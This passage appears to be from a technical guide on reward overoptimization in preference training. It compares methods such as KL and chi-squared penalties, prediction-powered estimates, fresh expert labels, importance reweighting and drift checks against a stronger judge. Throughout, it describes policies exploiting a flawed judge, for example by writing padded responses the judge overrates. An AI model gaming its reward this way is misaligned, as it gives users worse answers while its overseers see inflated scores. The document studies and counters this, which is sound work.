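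Suppose responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data point is a preference for $a$ over $b$. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of $a$ and $b$, so it is minimal whenever $b$ has zero probability. A policy that splits its output evenly between $a$ and $c$ therefore has the same loss as one that always writes $a$, even though its true average is 0.5, below the reference policy's 0.675. The supervised term removes this ambiguity by rewarding probability on $a$. Changing $\beta$ in DPO wouldn't do this, because it mainly rescales each example's gradient, while the supervised term also changes the gradient's direction.

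The method improved on DPO for two families of 7-billion-parameter chat models, but its theoretical guarantee is disputed. The equivalence behind the guarantee requires the set of reward models to have a convexity property, meaning roughly that a mixture of two candidates behaves like another candidate. Huang and colleagues argue that language models don't satisfy this property and prove that, without it, adding a supervised loss to DPO doesn't give a single-policy guarantee. The method fails in their example with four kinds of response. Adding the supervised loss still takes little extra compute, but a team shouldn't assume it prevents overoptimization.

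### Choosing a restraint

The choice depends mainly on what a team knows about its judge's errors.

| What the team knows | Restraint to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are small, including on rare responses | KL penalty or early stopping | Little improvement if a rare, bad class has the highest score |
| The judge's correlation with experts on the reference policy's responses | Chi-squared penalty with the weight set by that correlation | Too weak if the labels missed the bad class |
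| The correlation only roughly, and the true reward may be any function consistent with it | Worst-case training over those functions | Can be too cautious |
| Errors occur mainly on unfamiliar text | Support restriction | Misses bad responses made of familiar text |
| The feature behind the bias, with label counts for each value | Lower confidence bound for each value | Ignores a correction with the wrong form |
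| Only a fixed set of comparisons | Chi-squared preference optimization, or DPO with a supervised loss | Depends on the comparisons covering a good policy |

A team could also combine these restraints by subtracting uncertainty from the judge's scores while still using a KL penalty, as in the pessimism example. Clipping extreme scores has little downside and removes the heavy-tail problem whichever restraint the team uses.

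Every restraint in the table can also block a real improvement. Suppose the worked example had a fourth class of excellent responses that made up 0.5% of the reference policy's output. If $C(\pi)$ were limited to 3.6, its value for the best chi-squared policy above, the new class could make up at most 12% of the output, however good it was. A lower confidence bound would also penalize the class heavily, because 200 labels would include about one such response.

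Restraint also limited improvement in the pandemic simulator. The best restrained policy, which used a KL penalty on the situations reached, scored −10.24. That is about a fifth of the way from the reference policy's −12.26 to the −2.65 of a policy trained on the true reward. In the traffic and glucose settings, the chi-squared occupancy penalty allowed about 85% of the possible improvement. Those policies could improve a great deal while staying near familiar behavior, but the pandemic policy apparently could not. A team can't tell in advance which situation it is in, because a restraint penalizes a rare class of excellent responses and a rare class of overrated ones alike, and the team can't distinguish the two until experts label some of them.

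## Collecting true labels from the current policy

Having experts grade some responses from a rare class is the direct way to learn whether the class is excellent or overrated. In the worked example, the policy trained on the uncorrected judge at $\beta = 0.1$ writes padded responses 39% of the time. If experts grade 200 random responses from this policy, about 79 will be padded, compared with four in the original 200 labels.

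Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons of the policy's latest behavior throughout training, without pausing training to wait for raters. In eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. But their raters needed only a few seconds per pair. When an expert needs half an hour per response, a team has to label in batches and decide when to collect each batch, how large to make it and which responses to include.

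### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose the judge has scored $N$ responses from the current policy, and experts have graded $n$ others. The judge's average covers many responses but is biased, and the experts' average is unbiased but covers few. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the standard way to combine them, called the prediction-powered estimate:

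$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(\tilde y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[r(y_j) - R(y_j)\big]$$

The first term is the judge's average score on the unlabeled responses $\tilde y_i$, and the second is the average gap between judge and expert on the labeled responses $y_j$. If both sets come from the current policy, on the same mix of prompts, the judge's scores cancel in expectation and only the true average remains, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. It also stays unbiased if the team chooses which responses to label by some other rule, provided it knows each response's chance of selection and weights the labels accordingly.

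This cancellation fails when the labels come from an earlier policy. At $\beta = 0.1$ the judge's average is 0.768. Subtracting the gap of 0.041 measured on the earlier policy gives an estimate of 0.727, but the true average is 0.466. With 200 labels from the current policy, the measured gap is about 0.301, with a standard error of 0.02, and the estimate is close to the true average.

In this example, though, the team would do better to ignore the judge and average the 200 fresh labels, which gives a standard error of only 0.010. The gap between judge and expert varies more from response to response than the true reward does, so the judge's scores add more noise than they remove. (These figures assume that each expert label equals the true reward. Noisy labels would raise all the standard errors.)

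A tuned version avoids this problem by multiplying every judge score in the formula by a constant $\lambda$. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the best value is

$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R, r)}{\operatorname{Var}(r)}$$

with both quantities measured on the current policy's responses. Here $\lambda$ is −0.67. It is negative because the responses this policy writes tend to be worse when the judge scores them higher. The tuned estimate has a standard error of 0.006.

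### How many labels a judge can save

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between judge and expert on the current policy's responses. Even with unlimited judge scores, the tuned estimate has a variance of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

so $n$ labels and a judge are worth at most $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels without one. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 makes 200 labels worth 267, and it takes a correlation of 0.95 to make them worth 2,000. With a limited number of judge scores, $\rho^2 N/(N+n)$ replaces $\rho^2$. This follows from a variance formula that Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derive for training gradients.

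The saving isn't fixed, because training changes $\rho$.

| Training | Correlation $\rho$ | Most that one label can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 1.18 |
| $\beta = 0.4$ | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | −0.33 | 1.12 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | −0.78 | 2.5 |

A team that measured $\rho$ before training would expect the judge to save 15% of the labels, but at $\beta = 0.4$ it saves none. The 2.5 in the last row is also optimistic. It falls to 1.7 if expert labels vary by 0.1 around the true reward.

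The sign of $\rho$ is useful in itself. For the exact KL-penalized solution on one prompt,

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]}{d(1/\beta)} = \operatorname{Cov}_\pi(R, r)$$

so weakening the penalty raises the true average while the covariance is positive and lowers it once the covariance is negative. In the example, the true average peaks at a $\beta$ of about 0.37, which is where the correlation crosses zero. One batch of fresh labels therefore estimates both the policy's current quality and whether more training on the same judge would improve it. A batch of 200 measures a correlation near zero with a standard error of about 0.07, and real training only approximates the exact solution, so a small correlation of either sign means little.

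Frankel and colleagues also summarize two earlier limits. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2025 that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. Mani and colleagues showed the same year that the tuned estimate can be worse than one from the labels alone unless the correlation exceeds a threshold that depends on $n$. A small batch also gives a poor estimate of $\lambda$.

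Teams with several judges can chain them. A cheap judge scores most of the responses, a stronger one scores fewer and corrects the cheap judge's average, and experts correct the stronger judge on a handful. Cowen-Breen and colleagues propose a method that chooses how many responses to send to each combination of judges to minimize the estimate's variance within the budget. In their tests, it used cheap judges when the budget was small and brought in better ones as the budget grew. The method needs the covariances between all the judges and the true score, which would change along with $\rho$ during training.

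### Correcting the gradient

A better estimate of the policy's average doesn't change which responses training favors. For that, the correction has to enter the gradient. ABC-Align, the method that Frankel and colleagues propose, computes three gradients at each step:

- $g_{\text{true}}$, from the true labels on a small labeled batch;
- $g_{\text{judge}}$, from the judge's labels on the same small batch;
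- $g_{\text{many}}$, from the judge's labels on a large unlabeled batch.

It then combines them with two weights, $a$ and $b$:

$$\hat g = a\,g_{\text{true}} + b\,g_{\text{many}} + (1-a-b)\,g_{\text{judge}}$$

If both batches come from the same distribution, the two judge gradients have the same expected value, so the bias of $\hat g$ is $(1-a)$ times the bias of the judge's gradient. The weight $b$ affects only the variance. Setting $a = 1$ gives an unbiased gradient, the equivalent of the prediction-powered estimate. Setting $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ trains on the judge alone.

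Earlier methods fixed $a = 1$ and tuned only $b$. Frankel and colleagues allow some bias in exchange for less noise. With a very large unlabeled batch, the value of $a$ that minimizes the gradient's mean squared error is

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the judge's gradient bias and $S/n$ is the lowest variance that any choice of $b$ can reach when $a = 1$. A good judge or a tiny labeled batch pushes $a^*$ toward 0, and a bad judge or a large batch pushes it toward 1. The method estimates the weights during training from the gradients themselves. When a policy starts to exploit its judge, $B$ grows and the true labels should gain weight automatically.

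A fixed weight $a$ trains the policy on a blended reward, $aR + (1-a)r$, apart from some rescaling in GRPO. In the worked example, padded responses have the highest blended reward whenever $a$ is below 0.45, so at a weight of 0.4 the policy still moves toward padding. Minimizing the error of each step counts bias and noise equally, but over thousands of small steps the noise tends to average out while the bias accumulates. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that a bias remains while $a$ stays below 1 and describe a variant that removes it gradually.

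The experiments tested ABC-Align on reward models, DPO and GRPO, using Llama models with 3 billion parameters. In most tests, the judge was simulated by copying the true labels and flipping a fixed share at random. With true labels on 1% of the preference pairs and 20% of the judge's labels flipped, a reward model trained with ABC-Align ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70% for the unbiased method and 64% for training on the true labels alone.

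Randomly flipped labels favor no feature, so a policy can't exploit them. A more relevant test used labels from smaller reward models with real biases toward length and formatting. In that test, 5% of the pairs had true labels.

| Source of cheap labels | Agreement with people | True labels only | Pooled without correction | Unbiased method | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
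| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained network | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Oddly, in the last row, adding an untrained network's labels raised accuracy by five points. Those labels agree with people's only half the time, so they contain no information about people's preferences. Some of the gain must come from something else, perhaps smoother gradients. The comparison also has no error bars.

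The GRPO test is closest to the problem of a moving policy, because the current policy wrote eight responses to each math problem at each step. The judge scored every response, and responses to the labeled problems were also scored against the correct answer. Accuracy on new problems was 72.1% with 5% of the problems labeled and 75.2% with 30% labeled, between 1.5 and 2 points above the unbiased method. As the theory requires, the labeled and unlabeled prompts came from one distribution, the current policy wrote all the responses, and each labeled response received both kinds of score. For reward models and DPO, the labels and the unlabeled pairs come from one fixed dataset, so the correction is valid for that dataset but is not guaranteed to hold for what the policy writes later.

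### Predicting the missing rewards

*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses true rewards for 20% of prompts and a small network to predict the rest. Before training, the starting policy answers the labeled prompts. The method links each prompt to its seven most similar prompts and to the reasoning and answers written for it. It then trains a graph neural network, which passes information along these links, to predict whether an answer is correct. The network stays fixed during GRPO, when responses to labeled prompts receive their true reward and all others receive the predicted one.

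| Training rewards | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| True on 20% of prompts, the rest unused | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| True on 20%, predicted on the rest | 68.1 | 77.0 |
| Same, with each prediction flipped at random half the time | 67.1 | not run |
| True on all prompts | 70.5 | 79.1 |

The scores are averages over ten benchmarks in math, question answering and code. Luo and colleagues emphasize that the method reaches 97.3% of full supervision on the larger model, but training on the labeled fifth alone reaches 95.6%. Adding the predictions closes about 39% of the remaining gap to full supervision on the larger model and 69% on the smaller one.

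In the third row, the predictions are flipped half the time and so carry no information about whether an answer is correct, yet the smaller model kept four-fifths of its gain. Luo and colleagues describe this as robustness to noise, but it also suggests that most of the improvement came from training on more prompts, whatever rewards the predictor gave them. Predictions that are mostly wrong do harm, since flipping 90% of them cut the score by 21 points.

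The predictor's accuracy didn't decline over 410 training steps. It was 74.9% in the first third of training and 77.3% in the last, although the predictor was trained only on the starting policy's responses. This is encouraging, but the predictor's task was to predict whether answers were correct, and the result doesn't cover a policy that exploits a flaw in its judge. Luo and colleagues state that "systematic prediction bias and policy-dependent reward exploitation" lie outside their study.

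The label counts for both methods also don't carry over to expert grading. Once a math problem's answer is known, any number of responses can be scored against it without further labeling. The *MemReward* runs used 128 prompts per step with eight responses each, so about 1,100 labeled prompts supplied roughly 84,000 true rewards, all on the current policy's responses. An expert who grades essays would have to read every response. With a few hundred labels, a team can't correct the gradient at every step and has to use the labels to refit the judge's correction at a few points in training.

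### Choosing which responses to label

Random sampling from the policy is simplest, but most of the labels go to common responses. Also labeling responses with high judge scores can help a team find the judge's errors before training amplifies them, because training will move the policy toward those responses. The team can do this without suspecting any particular bias. In the worked example, the top 2% of the starting policy's responses by judge score are exactly the padded ones.

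Suppose the team chooses 200 responses to label, half at random and half from the top-scoring 2%. Finding the second half means generating and scoring about 5,000 responses, which takes little compute. The experts then grade about 102 padded responses, compared with four if all 200 were chosen at random.

The raw average of these labels is useless as an estimate of the judge's overall error, because padded responses are now heavily overrepresented. The average gap would be 0.35, when the true figure is 0.041. Weighting each label by the inverse of its relative chance of selection fixes this:

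$$\hat G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_j)}{t(y_j)}\,\big[r(y_j) - R(y_j)\big]$$

where $t$ is the distribution from which the team drew the labels. Each padded response gets a weight of $0.02/0.51 = 0.04$, and every other response gets a weight of 2. If expert labels vary by 0.1 around the true reward, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.011. Random sampling would give 0.010, so for almost no loss in precision the team gets 25 times as many labels on the class that matters.

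The random half is essential because it guarantees that no weight exceeds 2. If only 1% of the labels went to short responses, each of those labels would have a weight of 70, and the standard error would rise to about 0.05. If no labels went to short responses, no weighting could reveal an error on them.

Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, prove a related result for leaderboards that rank chatbots by human votes. These platforms often use earlier votes to choose which two models to show next. The ranking method weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair, and it gives the judge a separate $\lambda$ for each pair, so the judge loses influence only on pairs where it is inaccurate. A good judge lets the platform show expensive or unpopular pairs less often, which cut costs by up to 53%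 in simulations. But if the probability of showing a pair falls toward zero, and votes on that pair are at all unpredictable, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can improve at the usual rate of one over the square root of the number of rounds, however good a fixed judge is.

The leaderboard results assume a fixed population of prompts and a selection rule that stabilizes over time. A policy in training keeps changing, so the weights are valid only for the policy that wrote the responses. The team also has to choose each response before seeing its label and record the selection probability when choosing, because the team usually can't reconstruct that probability later.

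| How to choose | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | The judge's average error on current output | Rare classes |
| High judge scores | Overrated responses that training will favor | Good responses that the judge underrates |
| A rare feature, such as extreme length | The judge's error on that feature | Biases nobody has listed |
| Disagreement among reward models | Responses the models are unsure about | Errors the models share |

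Christiano and colleagues used the last method and found that it made some tasks worse than random selection.

### When to label again

Labels become less useful as the policy changes, and the effective sample size measures how useful they still are. A team can calculate it during training from the judge's scores alone, by grouping responses into score bins. Under the exact KL-penalized solution, a response's change in probability depends only on its prompt and its score, so for a given prompt, score bins capture all of the policy's change.

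A workable schedule is:

1. Before training, label a first batch from the starting policy, half at random and half from the highest scores.
2. At regular intervals, sample a few thousand responses from the policy, score them with the judge, and recalculate the effective sample size over score bins and bins for each suspected feature.
3. When it falls below half the number of labels, pause training and label a new batch from the current policy.
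4. Estimate the judge's error separately in each bin, update the correction and resume.
5. Label a small random batch at fixed intervals even if the trigger hasn't fired.

The threshold of one half is a rule of thumb. In the worked example, which starts with 200 random labels, training reaches it at a $\beta$ of about 0.18. Padded responses then make up 14% of the output, and the true average is 0.520, only slightly below where it began. A fresh batch of 200 randomly chosen, labeled responses would include about 28 padded ones, enough to show that the judge overrates them by about 0.65. If the team waited until $\beta = 0.1$, the true average would have fallen to 0.466.

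The fifth step covers changes that the bins can't detect, such as a more confident tone that increases the judge's error on medium responses without moving them to another bin.

A team with only 200 labels should save some for when the trigger fires. If it uses all of them on a random sample before training, it can expect to label four padded responses. If it uses 100 before training and 100 when the trigger fires, it can expect to label about 16.

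Fresh labels don't fix a correction that has the wrong form. If the correction is a straight line in length and the team refits it to 200 labels from the policy at $\beta = 0.1$, the corrected scores are 0.66 for short responses, 0.49 for medium ones and 0.36 for padded ones. The line now fits padded responses fairly well but overrates short ones, so the policy would stop producing medium responses, which are actually the best. Separate estimates for the three classes avoid this problem. With 79 labels on padded responses, the estimate for that class has a standard error of 0.011, compared with 0.05 for the original four labels.

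The new correction moves the policy again. If the team trained the policy from the start at $\beta = 0.1$ on scores corrected class by class, it would write 48% short responses, 52% medium ones and almost no padded ones. The newest batch has only about 30 labels on short responses, compared with 140 in the original batch. The team should keep its old labels, because each correction can move the policy back to a region that an earlier batch covered better.

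## Reweighting old labels to fit the new policy

A team that has spent its budget for expert labels can still refit its reward model or correction on the labels it has, weighting each one according to how likely the current policy is to produce the labeled response. Statisticians call this importance weighting. It requires only compute, but it can't work unless the old labels contain some evidence about what the policy now writes.

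### The weight of a preference pair

Suppose the reference policy wrote both responses in every labeled pair. If policy $\pi$ had written them, a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ would turn up with a probability proportional to

$$P(x)\;\pi(y_w\mid x)\;\pi(y_l\mid x)\;P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)$$

Dividing by the same expression for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels the first and last factors and leaves the weight

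$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Multiplying each old pair's Bradley–Terry loss by $w$ makes the average over the old pairs equal, in expectation, to the average loss over pairs that the new policy would generate. This holds if the prompts come from the same distribution as before and raters judge a given pair the same way whichever policy generated it. For a single graded response, the weight is $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

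*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), uses this weight to refit reward models. Weighted Preference Optimization, a 2024 variant of DPO, omits the denominator, multiplying each pair's loss by the policy's own probabilities without dividing by the reference policy's. This weighting is correct only if the reference policy wrote every response equally often, but it still raised DPO's win rate from 43.7% to 47.0% in Ackermann and colleagues' tests. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, by Phuc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), also applies importance sampling to DPO-style training, which can overoptimize even without a separate reward model.

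### Why a limited model needs a new fit

The linear length correction can't fit all three classes in the worked example, so the best-fitting line depends on how often each class occurs. The table compares two lines fitted to the 200 old labels, one with equal weights and one with weights for the policy at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Corrected score | Short | Medium | Long-padded | Typical error, reference policy | Typical error, new policy |
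|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Weighted for the new policy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| True reward | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | | |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error. A million more labels from the reference policy would leave the first row almost unchanged, because the line in that row is already the best fit for the reference policy. Weighting halves the error on the new policy but more than doubles it on the old one.

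Ackermann and colleagues make the same argument for reward models. With unlimited data, an ordinary reward model converges to the best fit on the reference policy's responses. After the first policy update, that model is generally no longer the best fit on the updated policy's responses, so the policy gradient is wrong too.

Reweighting helps only when the model can't represent the true reward exactly, because a model flexible enough to do so has the same best fit for every policy that the labels cover. In the worked example, a correction with a separate estimate for each class is flexible enough, and weighting doesn't change it because every label within a class gets the same weight.

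### The price in variance

At $\beta = 0.1$, the weights on single responses are 0.22 for short ones, 1.62 for medium ones and 19.7 for padded ones. To estimate how far the judge overrates the new policy, the team can multiply each old gap between judge and expert by its weight, add these up and divide by 200. With exactly four padded labels, the estimate is 0.301, which is correct. But each padded label contributes $19.7 \times 0.65 / 200 = 0.064$, and a random sample could easily contain two or six of them, which would give 0.17 or 0.43. The standard error is 0.13, compared with 0.02 for 200 fresh labels. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 200 introduces a slight bias but reduces the effect of one padded label to between 0.03 and 0.04.

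Reweighting works less well for preference pairs, because a pair's weight is the product of its two responses' ratios. A pair of padded responses has a weight of 388. By the coverage coefficient, 200 old pairs are worth about three fresh ones. Only about two of the 200 would compare a medium response with a padded one, but such comparisons would make up 36% of the pairs the new policy generates.

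The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove also grows with the largest weight, $W$. Let $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ be the average loss on the new policy's pairs, $\tilde\theta$ the weighted fit to $N$ old pairs, and $\theta^*$ the best possible fit. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\tilde\theta) - \mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W\,C_l\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

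$C_l$ is the largest possible loss on one pair, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well reward models of this kind can fit pure noise. Both terms vanish as $N$ grows, so the weighted fit is right in the limit. But keeping the second term fixed takes $W^2$ times as many pairs. With $W = 388$, $\delta = 5\%$ and the 278,496 pairs used in the paper's experiments, that term alone is twice the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing. Real responses have hundreds of tokens, and their weights can be far larger.

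Practitioners therefore shrink the weights, which reduces variance but adds bias. Flattening replaces $w$ with $w^\eta$ for some $\eta$ between 0 and 1, where 0 makes all weights equal. Relative weighting replaces the denominator of $w$ with a mixture of the old and new probabilities. If the old probabilities make up a share $\alpha$ of the mixture, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$.

### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

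Refitting the reward model after every policy update would be too slow, so Ackermann and colleagues do it in rounds:

1. Fit a reward model to labeled pairs from the reference policy.
2. Train the policy against it with PPO for 100,000 sampled responses.
3. Compute a weight for each old pair under the current policy, and refit the reward model with those weights.
4. Reset PPO's value network and optimizer, make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and return to step 2.

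They move the KL reference because the refitted reward model should be most accurate near the current policy. In the worked example, a second round at $\beta = 0.1$ with the reweighted line gives 61% short, 31% medium and 8% padded responses. The true average rises from 0.466 to 0.516. It is still just below the 0.524 before training because the new line scores medium responses too low.

The language experiments follow Gao and colleagues' design, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. This gold model labeled the pairs and later measured how often the policy's output beat a reference response. The main test trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, to summarize Reddit posts, using three random seeds.

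| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 17.8% ± 4.5 |
| DPO | 43.7% ± 0.7 |
| PPO | 62.9% ± 2.7 |
| Two rounds | 71.4% ± 2.9 |
| Three rounds | 73.6% ± 1.7 |

PPO and the three-round version each used 300,000 sampled responses, and the two-round version used 200,000. In single runs with three other summarization models, three rounds also beat PPO or GRPO by 9 to 28 points. On a chatbot task the gains were only about 3 points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeler and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4%. Refitting adds little time, since three rounds took 653 minutes and ordinary PPO took 549.

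### How much of the gain comes from the weights

These results are good evidence for the procedure as a whole, but weak evidence for importance weighting. All the main language experiments raise the weights to the power $\eta = 0.001$, which makes them nearly equal. A raw weight of $e^{100}$ becomes $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. The experiments also use relative weights with $\alpha = 0.9$, which cap every weight at 10 before the exponent is applied, so the largest possible weight is $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair that has become less likely by a factor of $e^{100}$ still gets a weight of about 0.90.

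Ackermann and colleagues suggest that, for responses of 106 tokens, $\eta = 0.001$ roughly amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios. The exact exponent would be 1/106 for one response, about nine times larger than 0.001, or 1/212 for a pair, about five times larger.

An ablation on a single seed separates some of the other changes.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
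| PPO with the value network and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Two rounds gain 9.0 points over PPO, and moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of them. Reweighting can therefore account for at most 1.1 points, about an eighth of the gain. Three rounds gain 12.1 points over PPO, which leaves at most 4.2 points for reweighting, about a third of the gain.

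Even these remainders may come from refitting in general rather than from the new weights. A second reward model trained on the same pairs with equal weights may make different random errors, so a policy that had learned to exploit the first model would lose some of its advantage. Running the full method with $\eta = 0$ would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't include that experiment. It does compare values of $\eta$ from 0.001 to 0.03. Two-round win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no trend, although the weights vary far more at 0.03. One of those runs scored 74.4%, while the two-round run in the ablation scored 68.6% with the same settings, so runs can differ by more than the 1.1 points in question.

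Moving the reference amounts to weakening the penalty. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches its exact solution, then after $m$ rounds

$$\pi \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{m\,r}{\beta}\right)$$

which is the solution of a single round at $\beta/m$. In the worked example, a second round at $\beta = 0.1$ with the uncorrected judge would lower the true average from 0.466 to 0.327. Moving the reference probably helped the summarization policy because its original penalty was too strong. A weaker penalty did improve ordinary PPO there, though no setting matched the full method. A team that copies only this step gives up part of its protection without making the reward model more accurate.

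Reweighting may also have little effect on large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affect a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades if the network can fit all its training labels. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a theoretical account of this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Similarly, in the worked example, the line fits every label exactly when no padded responses have labels, so any positive weights would give the same line. Penalizing large parameters restores some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton note that nobody knows how strong the penalty should be to produce the intended weighting.

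The best demonstration of real reweighting in Ackermann and colleagues' paper is a toy problem in which each action is a point in a plane and the reward model has one hidden layer of four units. Three rounds with the raw weights brought the policy close to the optimum, while ordinary PPO stalled. A model that small can't fit the whole reward surface, which is when the theory predicts that reweighting will help.

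### Synthetic labels on new responses

Another approach samples new responses from the policy and has software label them. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, start from a policy already trained with PPO:

1. Sample ten responses to each prompt and group those that mean the same thing.
2. Skip the prompt unless the largest group contains at least half of the responses.
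3. Prefer the response in the largest group that the old reward model scores highest, and reject a random response from the other groups.
4. Refit the reward model on the human and synthetic pairs together, and train a new policy against it.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8% to 50.2% with simulated raters and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human raters. With only 805 instructions, the gain with human raters could be due to chance. The synthetic labels agreed with the simulated raters 59% of the time, compared with 56% for labels made by ranking two responses with the old reward model.

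Unlike reweighting, this method gets responses from the region where the policy now operates. But it adds no new quality judgments, and step 3 can pass the old reward model's bias to the new one. The preferred responses averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449. In the worked example at $\beta = 0.1$, a group of five responses with the same meaning would include a padded one 92% of the time, and the judge would choose it. When Ackermann and colleagues rebuilt the method for their summarization task, it averaged 57.1%, below PPO's 62.9%, and varied widely between seeds.

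*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that adapts the reward model to the policy's latest responses during PPO without labeling them. The method sped up training and improved the true reward on a separate test set. Like any method without new labels, it relies on the assumption that what the old labels show about quality also holds for the new responses.

### Learning the weights from a small trusted set

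A team that can get even a small trusted set from the region it cares about doesn't have to rely on probability ratios. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn a weight for each old pair by differentiating through the reward model's training. They compute how the loss on the trusted set would change if a given pair counted slightly more, then raise or lower that pair's weight accordingly.

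They started with 155,577 human votes between chatbots and used science, math and coding comparisons as the trusted set. On held-out comparisons of the same kind, the loss was 0.663 without learned weights, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin flip, and 0.557 with them. Adding 110,000 pairs labeled by a judge to 45,000 labeled by humans made the reward model worse than human labels alone when every pair counted equally, but better when the weights were learned.

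When some older selection methods kept only the pairs that seemed most useful, those few pairs favored longer responses, which could teach a reward model to use length as a shortcut. Driss and colleagues tested reward models on fixed domains, but a policy's responses change during training, so a team training one would have to draw the trusted set from its current responses and keep renewing it.

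### Regions with no labels

Reweighting can't help where the team has no labels. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study systems such as recommenders, which observe a reward only for the action they took. If the old policy never took some action, the weighted estimate counts that action's reward as zero. This biases the estimate, and neither more data from the old policy nor capping large weights reduces the bias.

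In one of their examples, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy averages −0.1 while a bad one averages −0.7. If the bad policy takes unlabeled actions at least 60% of the time, a learner may choose it even with unlimited old data, because those actions count as zero, the best reward on that scale.

A language model gives every response some probability, but a finite set of labels can still miss a whole class of responses. If a set of 50 labels in the worked example includes no padded responses, the weighted estimate of the judge's average error is about 0.045, but the true average is 0.301.

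Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies: forbidding unlabeled actions, predicting their rewards from similar actions, and limiting how often the policy may take them. They found the third particularly effective and convenient. Such limits can also exclude good actions, so *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses old data for the actions that data covers and explores only the others. A team that can afford a few more expert labels should likewise collect them first for the kinds of response that the policy now writes and nobody has graded.

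## Detecting drift during training and auditing the result

A training run produces more checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) than experts can grade. A team therefore has to monitor signals that are easier to collect, pause training to get expert labels when those signals change, and set aside other expert labels to judge the finished policy. Three studies from 2026 tested such signals on policies trained against AI judges. In all three, the judge marks each criterion in a prompt's rubric as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

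### Comparing the training judge with a stronger one

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded the policy's responses to 1,000 other medical prompts. These test prompts came from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science prompts, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

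The size of the gap means little by itself, because one judge may be stricter than the other. But a fixed difference in strictness can't make one curve fall while the other rises.

As a remedy, the same study proposes leaving a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't rewarded every time. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy, with late averages taken over steps 400 to 600.

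| Prompts | Peak, full rubric | Late average, full rubric | Peak, half dropped | Late average, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.2% | 28.2% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

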